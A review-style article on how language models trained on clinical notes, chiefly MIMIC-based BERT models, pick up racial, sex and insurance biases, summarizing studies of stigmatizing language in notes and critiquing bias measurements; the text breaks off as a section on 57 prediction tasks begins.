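# Demographic and social bias in language models trained on clinical text, and how far alignment can reduce it

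## What does it mean for a language model to pick up bias from clinical text?

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Researchers and hospitals use these models to read doctors' and nurses' notes about patients, for instance to extract diagnoses, predict who will die or return to hospital, summarize a stay or suggest a treatment. A model has picked up a demographic bias from those notes when a patient's race, sex, language or insurance changes its output in a way the patient's medical condition does not justify.

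In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) took sentences from real hospital records, such as "The patient requested not to unwrap," and made two copies of each that differed only in whether "the patient" became "the white male patient" or "the black male patient". Soetan then measured the probability that ClinicalBERT, a language model, assigned to particular words in a blanked-out position. Across these sentences, the model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities when the patient was a Black man than when he was a white man. The study is small, and Soetan concedes that the inserted phrases may be rare in real notes. The model had not simply copied the word counts in the hospital's own notes, where "requested" was nearly twice as common for Black patients as for white ones (8.46 against 4.49 uses per 10,000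 words). Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the differences, but the word counts are weak evidence for this because they ignore the sentence in which a word appears.

### Clinical notes, and why so many come from Boston

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes about a patient. A nursing note may cover one shift, while a discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, from the chief complaint and the history of the illness to the final diagnoses. Notes are stored in the electronic health record (EHR), along with the patient's test results, prescriptions and coded data. Notes contain information that does not fit into a form, including the writer's opinion of the patient.

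Much of what researchers know about models trained on clinical notes comes from a single hospital. MIMIC is a public, de-identified collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012 and holds about 2 million notes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, which covers emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version's text collection has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. The collection has no nursing notes, and the curators cut the Social History section from every summary because it made patients easier to re-identify. Doctors usually record smoking, drinking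 and living conditions there, so the cut makes it harder to study what clinicians ask and which patients they ask.

One hospital dominates mostly because its records are easier to get. Anyone who completes a course on research with human participants and signs a data use agreement can work with MIMIC. Before another hospital could share its notes, it would have to remove everything that identifies a patient, and Johnson and colleagues say that the cost and complexity of this work are often the major barrier. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) gives "ease of access" as the reason for using MIMIC-III. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 84 models built on medical records in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* and found that almost all the language models trained on clinical text had used MIMIC-III. The exceptions, such as GatorTron,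 were trained on private records. Private records may not add much variety either, since Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* that every fairness study they reviewed used American hospitals.

This seriously limits research on bias, because writing habits and the mix of patients vary from place to place. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a systematic review, found that models commonly perform significantly worse at hospitals other than the one whose notes they were trained on. In one set of MIMIC-III records used in *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), 81% of the Boston patients were white and 83% spoke English. Alternatives are starting to appear. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) presents emergency department notes from a European project that is collecting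 them in five languages.

### How the models learn

Pretraining, the first stage, needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks. The training procedure hides a word, the model estimates a probability for every word that could stand there, and the procedure adjusts the model so that the true word becomes more probable. In symbols, the model estimates P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ), the probability of word i given all the words on both sides of it. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, gives the example of a sentence about the capital of France with the city missing. To fill that gap well, the model has to pick up a fact. ClinicalBERT is a BERT model that went through a further round of the same exercise on MIMIC-III notes. (Two groups published models under that name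 in 2019; Soetan tested the one by Alsentzer and colleagues.)

Current chatbots learned by predicting the next word from the words before it, P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). They write by adding the predicted word to the text and predicting again. This is why a doctor can ask a chatbot for a treatment plan, while a BERT-type model only supplies probabilities for a missing word or turns a note into a list of numbers for another program to use. Both training tasks can teach a model bias in the same way. If clinicians use a word more often about one group of patients, a model predicts that word better by taking the group into account, and nothing in either task separates medical knowledge from the habits of the clinicians who wrote the notes.

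Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. To predict readmission, for example, developers need discharge summaries labeled with whether the patient came back. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues pretrained their own model on MIMIC-III notes, froze it, and trained classifiers on its output for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or recognizing heart failure. Chatbot-style models can also be fine-tuned. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) turned MIMIC-III notes into questions about what happened to the patient later, and fine-tuned a language model on them. Bias can also enter through the labels. Most of the labels in *Hurtful Words* came from billing codes that the hospital assigned after the stay, and the study treated those codes as correct.

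Alignment is training after pretraining that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Usually people, or another model, compare two answers to a question and mark the better one. Preference optimization then trains the model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer. Whoever builds the pairs decides what counts as better, and fairness can be one of the criteria. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024), a "teacher" model answers a neutral medical question, a second step adds demographic details to the same question, and a ranking of the resulting answers is used in training. BERT-type models do not normally go through alignment because they don't write answers to compare. This is a problem for the study of clinical bias, because alignment researchers mostly don't work on the models with the best-documented exposure to hospital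 notes.

### What "bias" can refer to

Researchers use the word for at least four things that a model can find in notes, and only some of them are faults.

Some diseases are more common in one demographic group than another. Sickle cell disease, for example, is far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, and a model that ignored this would be worse. Anadria and colleagues describe an attempt to take gender out of notes by deleting the most gendered words, which removed clinical terms such as "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis" along with "he" and "she". But how often a disease appears in notes can differ from how often it occurs. Zhang and colleagues point out that hypertension is about equally common in men and women, yet 55.8% of the MIMIC-III patients they identified as having it were men. Men also made up 55 to 56% of the patients in their prediction tasks,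 so the imbalance probably reflects who is admitted to intensive care and has little to do with blood pressure.

A model can also pick up bias from differences in care. If clinicians treat some patients more readily than others with the same condition, the notes and orders record that gap, and a model that learns to predict treatment learns the gap as if it were the standard. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) simulated this by assigning a treatment more often to white patients than to Black patients with the same condition. A simple model trained on nursing notes, with every explicit mention of race removed, then reproduced the gap in its recommendations. Keeling recounts a well-known case that did not involve notes, in which an American program picked patients for extra care by their predicted cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black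 patients had to be sicker to qualify.

Clinicians can also describe the same behavior in different words. "Declined" is fairly neutral, and "refused" is less so. Wording that doubts, blames or disparages the patient is called stigmatizing language. In Soetan's count, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients. "Declined" was also more common in notes about Black patients (8.46 against 5.96), so the difference in "refused" may not reflect biased wording. Perhaps Black patients turned down more of what the staff offered, or perhaps the staff wrote it down more often. Word counts are not enough to tell which. The samples also seem small, since every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, as would happen if the notes about them held about 2,100 words.

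The last difference is in what gets recorded. If a nurse asks one patient about smoking but not another, the second patient's note won't mention smoking, and a model may treat the omission as a "no". Whole records can be missing too. Keeling notes that immigrants often receive care from several institutions, and so tend to drop out of datasets that follow patients over time.

### The demographic swap test and the fairness gaps

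The most direct way to check a model for bias is the demographic swap test, in which researchers give it the same case twice, change only the patient's stated group, and compare the answers. Soetan's sentences are one version of this test. With chatbots, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are short written patient cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) varies the patient's race and sex in vignettes about pain, using four races and two sexes, and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. It also tests whether a patient's name alone changes the answer.

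For a fill-in-the-blank model, the difference is easy to put into a number:

score = log P(word | sentence, group) − log P(word | sentence, reference group)

Suppose a model gives "requested" a probability of 2% for a white man and 1.5% for a Black man. With natural logarithms, the score is ln 0.015 − ln 0.020, or about −0.29, where zero would mean no difference.

Testing chatbots for bias takes more care because their answers vary from one run to the next. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, took 200 patients from published case reports, changed only the race, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write several reports for each version. In one example, GPT-3.5 diagnosed HIV in the Black patient, tuberculosis in the Asian patient and a cyst in the white patient, even though the symptoms were the same. Both models are several generations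 old, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

A swap test can show that a model's output changes with the patient's group, but deciding whether that change is wrong requires medical judgment. Race should not change how pain is treated, but it may reasonably change how early a doctor considers sickle cell disease. A model that passes the test may still be biased, because it can pick up a patient's group from the wording of real notes. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites a study that found little bias within ClinicalBERT itself but found disparities between groups when the model was used on real patient data.

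With real data, researchers compare how often the model is right for each group. Zhang and colleagues use three measures. The invented figures below illustrate them for a model that flags patients as having a disease.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | |
| Sick and flagged | 30 | 12 | |
| Sick but missed | 10 | 8 | |
| Healthy but flagged | 6 | 8 | |
| Healthy and not flagged | 54 | 72 | |
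| Flagged, out of all patients | 36% | 20% | Parity gap: 16 points |
| Flagged, out of the sick (recall) | 75% | 60% | Recall gap: 15 points |
| Not flagged, out of the healthy (specificity) | 90% | 90% | Specificity gap: 0 |

The false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags, is 100% minus specificity, so here it is 10% in both groups. The recall gap is the one that hurts patients in this example, because the model misses 40% of the sick people in group B and 25% of those in group A. The parity gap is harder to interpret because group A has twice as much disease. If the model found 15 of the 20 sick people in group B, its recall would be the same in both groups, but it would still flag only 23% of group B, leaving a parity gap of 13 points. Closing one gap can leave another open, as it does here, or even widen it. Zhang and colleagues prioritize recall because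 they consider missing a sick patient worse than a false alarm. They also point out that a useless model that never flags anyone has a specificity gap of zero.

### Which models the evidence is about

Wornow and colleagues sorted 50 medical language models, of which 23 learned mainly from clinical text, 24 from biomedical literature and 3 from general academic text. They left out general models such as ChatGPT. All these kinds of model are worth keeping apart because a finding about one is often repeated as though it held for the others.

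Evidence about what models learn from hospital notes has to come from models trained on them, such as ClinicalBERT and the model built for *Hurtful Words*, both small by current standards. Models trained on medical literature learn from journal prose, and their training data may include no nursing notes. SciBERT was similarly trained on scientific papers. It produced the completion in *Hurtful Words* that sends a belligerent white patient to hospital and a Black one to prison, so that result is not evidence about notes. The model built for *Hurtful Words* draws on both kinds of text, because Zhang and colleagues made it by training SciBERT further on notes from MIMIC.

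Most of the evidence about treatment recommendations comes from general models, including the GPT-3.5 reports and the 2026 pain vignettes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), which examines model internals, also studies a general model, Google's Gemma 2. Where such a model got a bias is usually unknown. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could reproduce some published case reports word for word, so its training data very likely included medical literature. MIMIC is a less likely source. Its host, PhysioNet, forbids users to share the data with third parties, and in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) it tells anyone using a cloud service to verify that the provider will not train on the data. Clinical notes from elsewhere could still have been used, since the companies do not publish full lists of their training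 data.

By June 2026, general models were doing better than specialized ones, at least at reading clinical notes, whereas in 2023 Wornow and colleagues wrote that general models tended to do worse on medical tasks. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about discharge summaries, and general models scored highest, with GPT-5.4 answering 98.28% of the content questions correctly. The smaller MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training, scored 62.08%, below the 66.69% of its general counterpart. Hospitals therefore have good reason to choose a general model to read their notes, but most of the direct evidence on what models learn from notes still comes from models related to BERT.

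## What biases do clinical notes contain?

Several large studies of hospital notes have found that American clinicians use blaming or doubting words more often about Black patients than about white patients. The odds range from about 20% higher to two and a half times as high, partly because the researchers counted different words. Differences by sex and language are smaller, and some studies find none. The gap between patients with public and private insurance can be as wide as the racial gap.

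### Words that blame the patient

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, studied 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at an academic hospital in Chicago. They chose history and physical notes, which record why the patient came, the medical history and the plan, because other clinicians later draw on them when writing their own. They searched for 15 descriptors, including "noncompliant", "aggressive", "refuse" and "exaggerate". Some matches would not be negative descriptions of a patient, since a "non-compliant balloon" is equipment and "compliant" is praise. So they labeled 6,818 sentences by hand as negative, positive or out of context, and trained a classifier on two-thirds of them. On the remaining third, the classifier's output matched the human labels well (an F1 score of 0.935, where 1 is perfect).

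Sun and colleagues found that about 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor in their notes. The odds were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24), after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors. At that ratio, if 5% of white patients had a negative descriptor in their notes, about 12% of comparable Black patients would. The odds ratio was 2.88 when the researchers left out everyone diagnosed with delirium, substance use or mental illness, so those diagnoses do not explain the gap.

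Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found a smaller gap in 48,651 admission notes from another academic hospital. They took their word lists from published guidelines on writing about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain. They found a stigmatizing term in 2.5% of the notes, and the probability was 0.67 percentage points, or about a quarter, higher for Black patients than for white patients. Among patients with diabetes, the gap was 2.11 points. When they repeated the analysis with the neutral alternatives recommended in the same guidelines, they found no racial pattern. The 2.5% figure may be too low, because they also report 5,768 uses of "abuse" in a table, almost five for every note they flagged. They seem to have used a narrower list of terms for the 2.5% than for the table.

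*A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found bias in the same direction in maternity care, where Black patients had higher odds of a negative descriptor in five types of note.

A patient's diagnosis can affect the language of clinical notes as much as race does. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, reexamined the Chicago notes and found negative descriptors in 15% of those about patients with sickle cell disease, 14% for patients with opioid use disorder, 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease, and 3% for non-Black patients with none of the conditions studied. In a model that included all the patients, opioid use disorder raised the probability of a negative descriptor 1.4 times as much as being Black did. Sun and colleagues used largely the same notes, so these results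 do not independently confirm the racial gap. But they suggest that some of the hostility toward patients with sickle cell disease comes from suspicion about opioids, which doctors prescribe for the severe pain the disease causes.

### Words that doubt the patient

A clinician can also cast doubt on what a patient says. Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, read 600 notes from an outpatient clinic and identified three ways of doing this: quotation marks, as in a patient who had a "reaction" to a drug; judgment words such as "claims" and "insists"; and evidentials, which present the patient's account as hearsay ("she reports that the headache started yesterday" instead of "the headache started yesterday"). They then counted all three in 9,251 notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients. Notes about Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of containing a quotation,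 1.25 times the odds of containing a judgment word, and slightly more evidentials (0.32 more per note).

Quotation marks and evidentials do not always imply that a clinician doubts the patient. Medical schools encourage students to quote patients, and an evidential may only record where the information came from. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, therefore dropped both and kept more explicit terms. These included "claims", "insists", "adamant", "malingering", "drug seeking" and "poor historian", a label for a patient who gives an unclear account of the illness. Human reviewers labeled example sentences to train a classifier to recognize when a term implies doubt, as in "insists he has stopped drinking", and when it does not, as when a patient insists on seeing a cardiologist.

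The study covered 13,065,081 notes about more than 1.5 million patients in one health system in the mid-Atlantic states. Only 0.82% of the notes contained an undermining term. The adjusted odds of a note containing one were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and the large sample makes this estimate precise (1.27 to 1.32). The gap was wider for terms that question a patient's competence, such as "poor historian" (odds ratio 1.50), than for terms that question honesty (1.16). The absolute difference is small, with undermining terms in a little over 1% of notes about Black patients and under 0.8% of notes about white patients. Beach and colleagues argue that these explicit terms are only a small part of the problem, since clinicians have many subtler ways to signal doubt. That is plausible, but the study did not measure them.

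The exception was "drug seeking" and similar terms, which clinicians used less often about Black patients than about others, after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the words. If so, clinicians' awareness of stereotypes affects some of the bias in notes, and a list of notorious terms may miss the words clinicians use instead.

Notes can also be biased in a patient's favor. The qualitative study *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* found that physicians express both positive and negative attitudes. In the 13 million notes, clinicians were less likely to call a Black patient a "good historian" or something similar than a white patient (odds ratio 0.82), and more likely to describe an Asian patient that way (1.30). Asian patients also had lower odds of an undermining term (0.85), while the overall odds for Hispanic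 patients were about the same as for white patients (0.99).

Beach and colleagues built their classifier on ClinicalBERT, in which Soetan found racial differences. They consider it unlikely that their classifier is less accurate for one racial group than another, but this is worth testing, because a classifier that classified the same sentence differently depending on the patient's race would distort the comparison.

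### How common such language is

Published estimates of the share of notes with stigmatizing or doubting language range from under 1% to 71%. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* found such language in 0.6% of 15 million notes from care providers that serve many poor patients. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) found it in 71% of 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals. Its word list included "denies" and "reports", each of which appeared in about 42% of the notes. Doctors learn these words as standard phrasing ("denies chest pain"), and most probably don't intend them to express doubt. "Claims", which does imply doubt, appeared in 0.27% of the notes.

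Other definitions give results in between. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that put the share at 43 to 59%, depending on the type of note. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review, found that researchers define such language and look for it in different ways. Prevalence figures are therefore hard to interpret without the word lists used to produce them.

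The racial gap depends less on which list of words is used. Lee and colleagues found that the adjusted odds of doubting words were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, close to the 1.29 for the much rarer terms in the 13 million notes. They also counted filler words such as "a" and "the" to check whether clinicians write differently about Black patients in general, and found no difference by race. This makes it less likely that longer notes or some other general difference in style explains the gap in doubting words.

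### Sex, insurance, language and weight

The evidence on sex is mixed, and most of the differences are small. In *Testimonial Injustice*, physicians used judgment words and evidentials about equally often for women and men, but notes about women had 1.22 times the odds of containing a quotation. Himmelstein and colleagues found no overall difference by sex. Among patients with substance use disorder, notes about women were slightly less likely to contain stigmatizing terms. Subtler differences may exist outside these word lists. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, which analyzed 1.8 million critical care notes, reports that physicians focused more on emotion, and were more impersonal, when writing about women. This finding depends on a large inference from patterns in physicians' words to what they were attending to.

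*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* found stigmatizing language in 62% of 366 notes about transgender and other gender-expansive patients, against 26% of 388 notes about other patients. Part of this gap arises because the study counted misgendering, such as using the wrong pronoun, as stigmatizing. Misgendering was the most frequent problem, and clinicians rarely misgender other patients. It is still a real fault in the notes, but including it means the gap is not comparable with the racial gaps above.

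Insurance has received less attention than race, but the differences can be just as large. In the Chicago notes, patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, had 2.66 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with privately insured patients. For Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, the ratio was 2.08. Unmarried patients had 2.12 times the odds of married ones. The maternity study also found more negative descriptors for patients with public insurance or none. In the safety-net notes, the adjusted odds were 2.6 times as high with Medicare, 2.4 times as high for homeless patients and 10.1 times as high for patients with two or more chronic conditions. That last figure may be partly due to sicker patients having more notes, since each note is another chance for a stigmatizing term to appear.

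Himmelstein and colleagues found that patients who preferred a language other than English were about as likely as English speakers to have stigmatizing terms in their notes. The estimate is imprecise (0.49 percentage points higher, confidence interval from 0.17 lower to 1.16 higher) because only about a tenth of the patients preferred another language. In the 13 million notes, clinicians questioned the honesty of Hispanic patients less often than that of white patients, but after adjustment they were more likely to call Hispanic patients poor historians or something similar (odds ratio 1.20). Beach and colleagues suggest that language barriers with older patients may be a reason. If so, clinicians are blaming patients for communication problems that an interpreter might have solved.

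Sun and colleagues, Himmelstein and colleagues, and Beach and colleagues did not compare patients by weight, and none of their word lists contains terms about body size. Their results therefore do not show whether clinicians write more harshly about heavier patients.

### Is the writer's attitude the cause?

The researchers in the larger studies saw only the notes and not the encounters, so they cannot separate what patients did from how staff described it. Soetan's counts of "refused" have the same limitation. Sun and colleagues point out that racial differences in following treatment often reflect distrust of medicine or lack of money, so "noncompliant" may accurately describe a patient's behavior while unfairly characterizing the reason for it. To separate patients' behavior from staff's descriptions, researchers would need to compare notes with recordings of the visits.

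Statistical adjustment helps with some of this, but it can account for too much or too little. In the 13 million notes, the odds ratio for Black patients was 1.55 before adjustment. It fell to 1.46 after adjustment for age, sex, insurance and interpreter use, and to 1.29 after also adjusting for diagnoses of substance use and mental illness, department and type of clinician. If clinicians diagnose substance use disorder more readily in Black patients, adjusting for that diagnosis hides part of the bias. Sun and colleagues also gave unadjusted estimates because insurance and illness are partly results of inequality. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income or education, so some of their racial gap may be a gap between richer and poorer patients.

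Differences between physicians explain part of the racial gap in *Testimonial Injustice*. The odds ratio for quotations fell from 1.94 to 1.48 after the researchers accounted for which physician wrote each note. Some physicians used doubting language more often about all their patients, and Black patients were more likely to see those physicians. This part of the gap does not require any physician to treat two patients differently, but it is still unclear why the physicians who see more Black patients write this way. Himmelstein and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no clustering by author, so a few harsh writers do not account for their result.

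Adjusting for insurance, diagnosis and author matters when judging clinicians, but pretraining makes no such adjustment. The unadjusted gaps, which were wider in both of Beach's studies, are therefore closer to what the training data contains.

### How the wording affects the next reader

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording on readers because the researchers control the text. In a 2018 experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, 413 medical students and residents each read one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in pain. In the neutral note, he "is not tolerating the oxygen mask" and has pain of 10 out of 10, while in the stigmatizing note he "refuses" the mask and is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10".

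Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. Residents who read the stigmatizing note also chose less aggressive pain treatment (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). The medical facts were identical, so this is good evidence that a note's wording and framing can change care. The experiment does not isolate the effect of any single word, because the two notes differed in about 20 places and the stigmatizing one included irrelevant details, such as the patient spending time with friends outside a McDonald's. The researchers took the stigmatizing language from real records, but a typical note contains much less of it.

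A single label may be enough to change a clinician's treatment recommendation in some cases. Himmelstein and colleagues cite vignette studies in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for someone described as a "substance abuser" than for someone described as having a substance use disorder.

*Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (Wesevich, Langan and colleagues, 2024) tested speech instead of writing. The researchers played recorded handoffs, the briefings clinicians give when they pass a patient to the next shift, to 169 residents and medical students. The biased versions came from real handoffs about Black patients, although the recordings did not mention race. Listeners again had worse attitudes toward the patient after a biased version (22.9 versus 25.2 on a scale from 8 to 40).

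The results on memory are weaker. After a biased handoff, 88% of listeners recalled a key clinical fact, compared with 92% after a neutral one. This difference could easily be due to chance. When the wording blamed the patient, recall was 77%, compared with 93%. Only two of the scripts contained blaming language, so other features of those scripts may explain more of this difference than the blame does. The biased versions were also longer and more colloquial, and fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part.

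Neither experiment followed real patients, and Sun and colleagues call for research on how negative descriptors affect a patient's care over time. The effects may last, partly because clinicians copy text. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documentation. One clinician's "noncompliant" can therefore reach many later readers and appear many times in a model's training data.

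## How does training on notes pass these biases to a model?

Training on notes rewards a model for learning clinicians' habits along with the medicine. After training on Boston notes, one model linked most of the diseases tested to men. Simple models can also infer a patient's race from notes with every mention of race deleted. It is harder to say how much of a model's bias comes from the notes and how much from earlier training text.

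### Why word prediction rewards the link

For each hidden word, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log P(word), where P(word) is the probability the model gave to the word the clinician wrote. The penalty is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training then adjusts the model in whatever way lowers the average penalty.

Suppose a sentence reads "patient ___ medication", and nurses fill the gap with "refused" 20% of the time for group A and 10% of the time for group B. (These figures are invented, and the groups are the same size.) A model that ignores the group does best by predicting 15% every time. If we count only whether the word is "refused" or something else, its average penalty is 0.423. A model that predicts 20% for group A and 10% for group B gets 0.413. The saving is small, but similar savings are available across millions of sentences. In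 general:

average penalty ignoring the group − average penalty using the group = I(word; group | context) ≥ 0

The term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the patient's group helps predict the word once you have read the rest of the text. It is zero only if clinicians choose words the same way for both groups in that context. For a given difference in word choice, its value is the same whether group A turns down more medication, is offered more, or has nurses who prefer the harsher word.

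Learning sound medical knowledge reduces a model's prediction error in the same way as learning a bias. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021) call a learned link "accurate" if medical statistics support it and "conflicting" if they do not. They studied ClinicalBERT and an older kind of model, BioWordVec, both trained on MIMIC-III. They report that "breast cancer" and "anxiety" were closer to female words, as the medical literature would suggest, but "depression" was closer to male words, although doctors diagnose it more often in women. The distinction can be hard to apply even with statistics. They also argue that women's higher rates of diagnosed mental illness partly reflect how doctors diagnose. If so, a link between depression and women would not be accurate either.

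A model can use the patient's group only if the text reveals it. Often the text states it openly, with a pronoun or a phrase such as "55 yo African American male". BERT-type models also learn to infer a patient's sex from the illness, because their training sometimes hides the pronoun and has them predict it. As Keeling explains, these models turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole passage. The vector for "refused" can therefore reflect the patient's group, and any program that uses the vectors to predict death or readmission receives that information too.

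### What one model learned about men and women

Zhang and colleagues published the founding study, *Hurtful Words*, in 2020. In its best-known example, they gave SciBERT a sentence adapted from a MIMIC note, in which a patient "became belligerent and violent" and was "sent to" a blank. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was "caucasian" or "white", and "prison" when the patient was "african", "african american" or "black". SciBERT had not yet been trained on notes, so its answers can't be attributed to that training. Zhang and colleagues used this single example to motivate the study, not to measure bias.

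For the model they had trained on notes, they used the log-probability bias score, which Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. The score compares two versions of a sentence. The first hides only the word for the patient's sex, as in "this is a 45 yo ___ with a history of diabetes". The second hides the disease as well. The association between "man" and diabetes is then

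association(man, diabetes) = log [ P(man | disease shown) / P(man | disease hidden) ]

and the bias score is association(man, diabetes) − association(woman, diabetes).

Suppose that showing the word "diabetes" raises the probability of "man" from 40% to 50% and lowers that of "woman" from 40% to 20%. With natural logarithms, the associations are ln(50/40) = 0.22 and ln(20/40) = −0.69, so the bias score is 0.92. Dividing by the original probability matters because a model trained on notes about more men than women may favor "man" whatever the disease.

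Soetan's score is calculated in the opposite direction, with the patient's group stated and the other word hidden. The two methods can give different results for the same model because BERT's probabilities do not have to be consistent with each other. If they were perfectly consistent, Bayes' theorem would make the two scores equal.

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to eight topics before and after training SciBERT further on MIMIC-III notes. A positive score in the table means the topic is linked to men.

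| Topic | SciBERT | After training on notes | Men among MIMIC-III patients with the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86 | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84 | 55.8% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72 | 51.9% |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | 0.62 | 58.7% |
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54 | 57.4% |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |

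Before the extra training, the difference between the sexes was statistically significant for two topics, both leaning toward women, and afterwards it was significant for seven, all leaning toward men. Zhang and colleagues compared the same model before and after, so this is good evidence that the notes changed it. The significance tests add little evidence, because they used up to 18,000 sentences per topic, many of which presumably differed only in an age or an abbreviation.

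Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had absorbed the gender ratios in the notes, but their figures fit this only loosely. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that about 56% of all MIMIC-III patients are men, so a model that had learned only these ratios would score about 0.01 for diabetes, rather than the 1.07 it did score. It would score about 0.36 for HIV and about −0.31 for mental illness, where women were the majority. Either the training exaggerated the link to men, or the score partly reflects something odd about the test sentences, such as how the model handles a sentence with two blanks. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also used the score only for gender, so it did not directly measure what the model had learned about race from the notes.

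How biased a model appears can also depend on the measure used. Sogancioglu and colleagues measured how close the vectors for diseases were to a "gender direction" and found ClinicalBERT less biased than BioWordVec. But Kurita and colleagues found that a measure of this kind detected no significant bias in ordinary BERT, although their own score detected it in every category they tested. ClinicalBERT may therefore have scored better because the measure works poorly on BERT-type models.

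### Race and behavior words in ClinicalBERT

Soetan's 2026 audit did test race, using 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and eight combinations of race and sex, with white men as the reference group. ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black patients of both sexes. It also gave "declined" a lower probability for them, so it did not simply portray them as uncooperative. Soetan interprets this as the model describing Black patients less often as making decisions of any kind. "Agitated" was less probable for Black patients and more probable for Hispanic and Asian men.

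The audit reports t-statistics, which show how consistent these differences in probability are across sentences. It doesn't report how large the differences were. The strongest t-statistic was 5.9, for "requested" with Black men. Together with the reported p-values, the t-statistics imply that the tests used very few sentences, about 13 for "requested", 9 for "agitated" and 5 for "confused". The result for "requested" is still strong at that sample size, with an average difference about 1.6 times its standard deviation. Most of the others are much weaker, and two have p-values of 0.050.

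Soetan reports that all 17 findings remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for testing many words and groups at once. But a result with a p-value of 0.050 can survive that correction only if every other test in the batch is significant too. The correction therefore seems to have covered only the findings that were already significant, when it should have covered every test run. With 17 words and seven comparison groups, there could have been over 100 tests, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance.

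The audit's main claim is that the model generated most of its bias, because 21 of 32 significant findings ran against the word counts in the notes. The tables list only 17 significant findings, so readers cannot check that figure. Soetan calls the reversed findings "amplification", a confusing name for differences that run opposite to the data. A simpler explanation for the reversals is BERT's earlier training on Wikipedia and books. ClinicalBERT may have learned what usually follows "the black male patient" mostly from that text, especially if clinicians rarely write the phrase. Keeling warns that such general pretraining makes it harder to trace a clinical model's biases to its clinical data. Since the study cited in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found little bias within ClinicalBERT, the audit is best read as a reason to run a larger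 test.

### Gaps in 57 predictions

Zhang and colleagues also compared groups of patients on their 57 prediction tasks. The classifiers received the model's vectors, the patient's age and three scores of how ill the patient was on admission. With that many tasks, about three would show a significant gap by chance.

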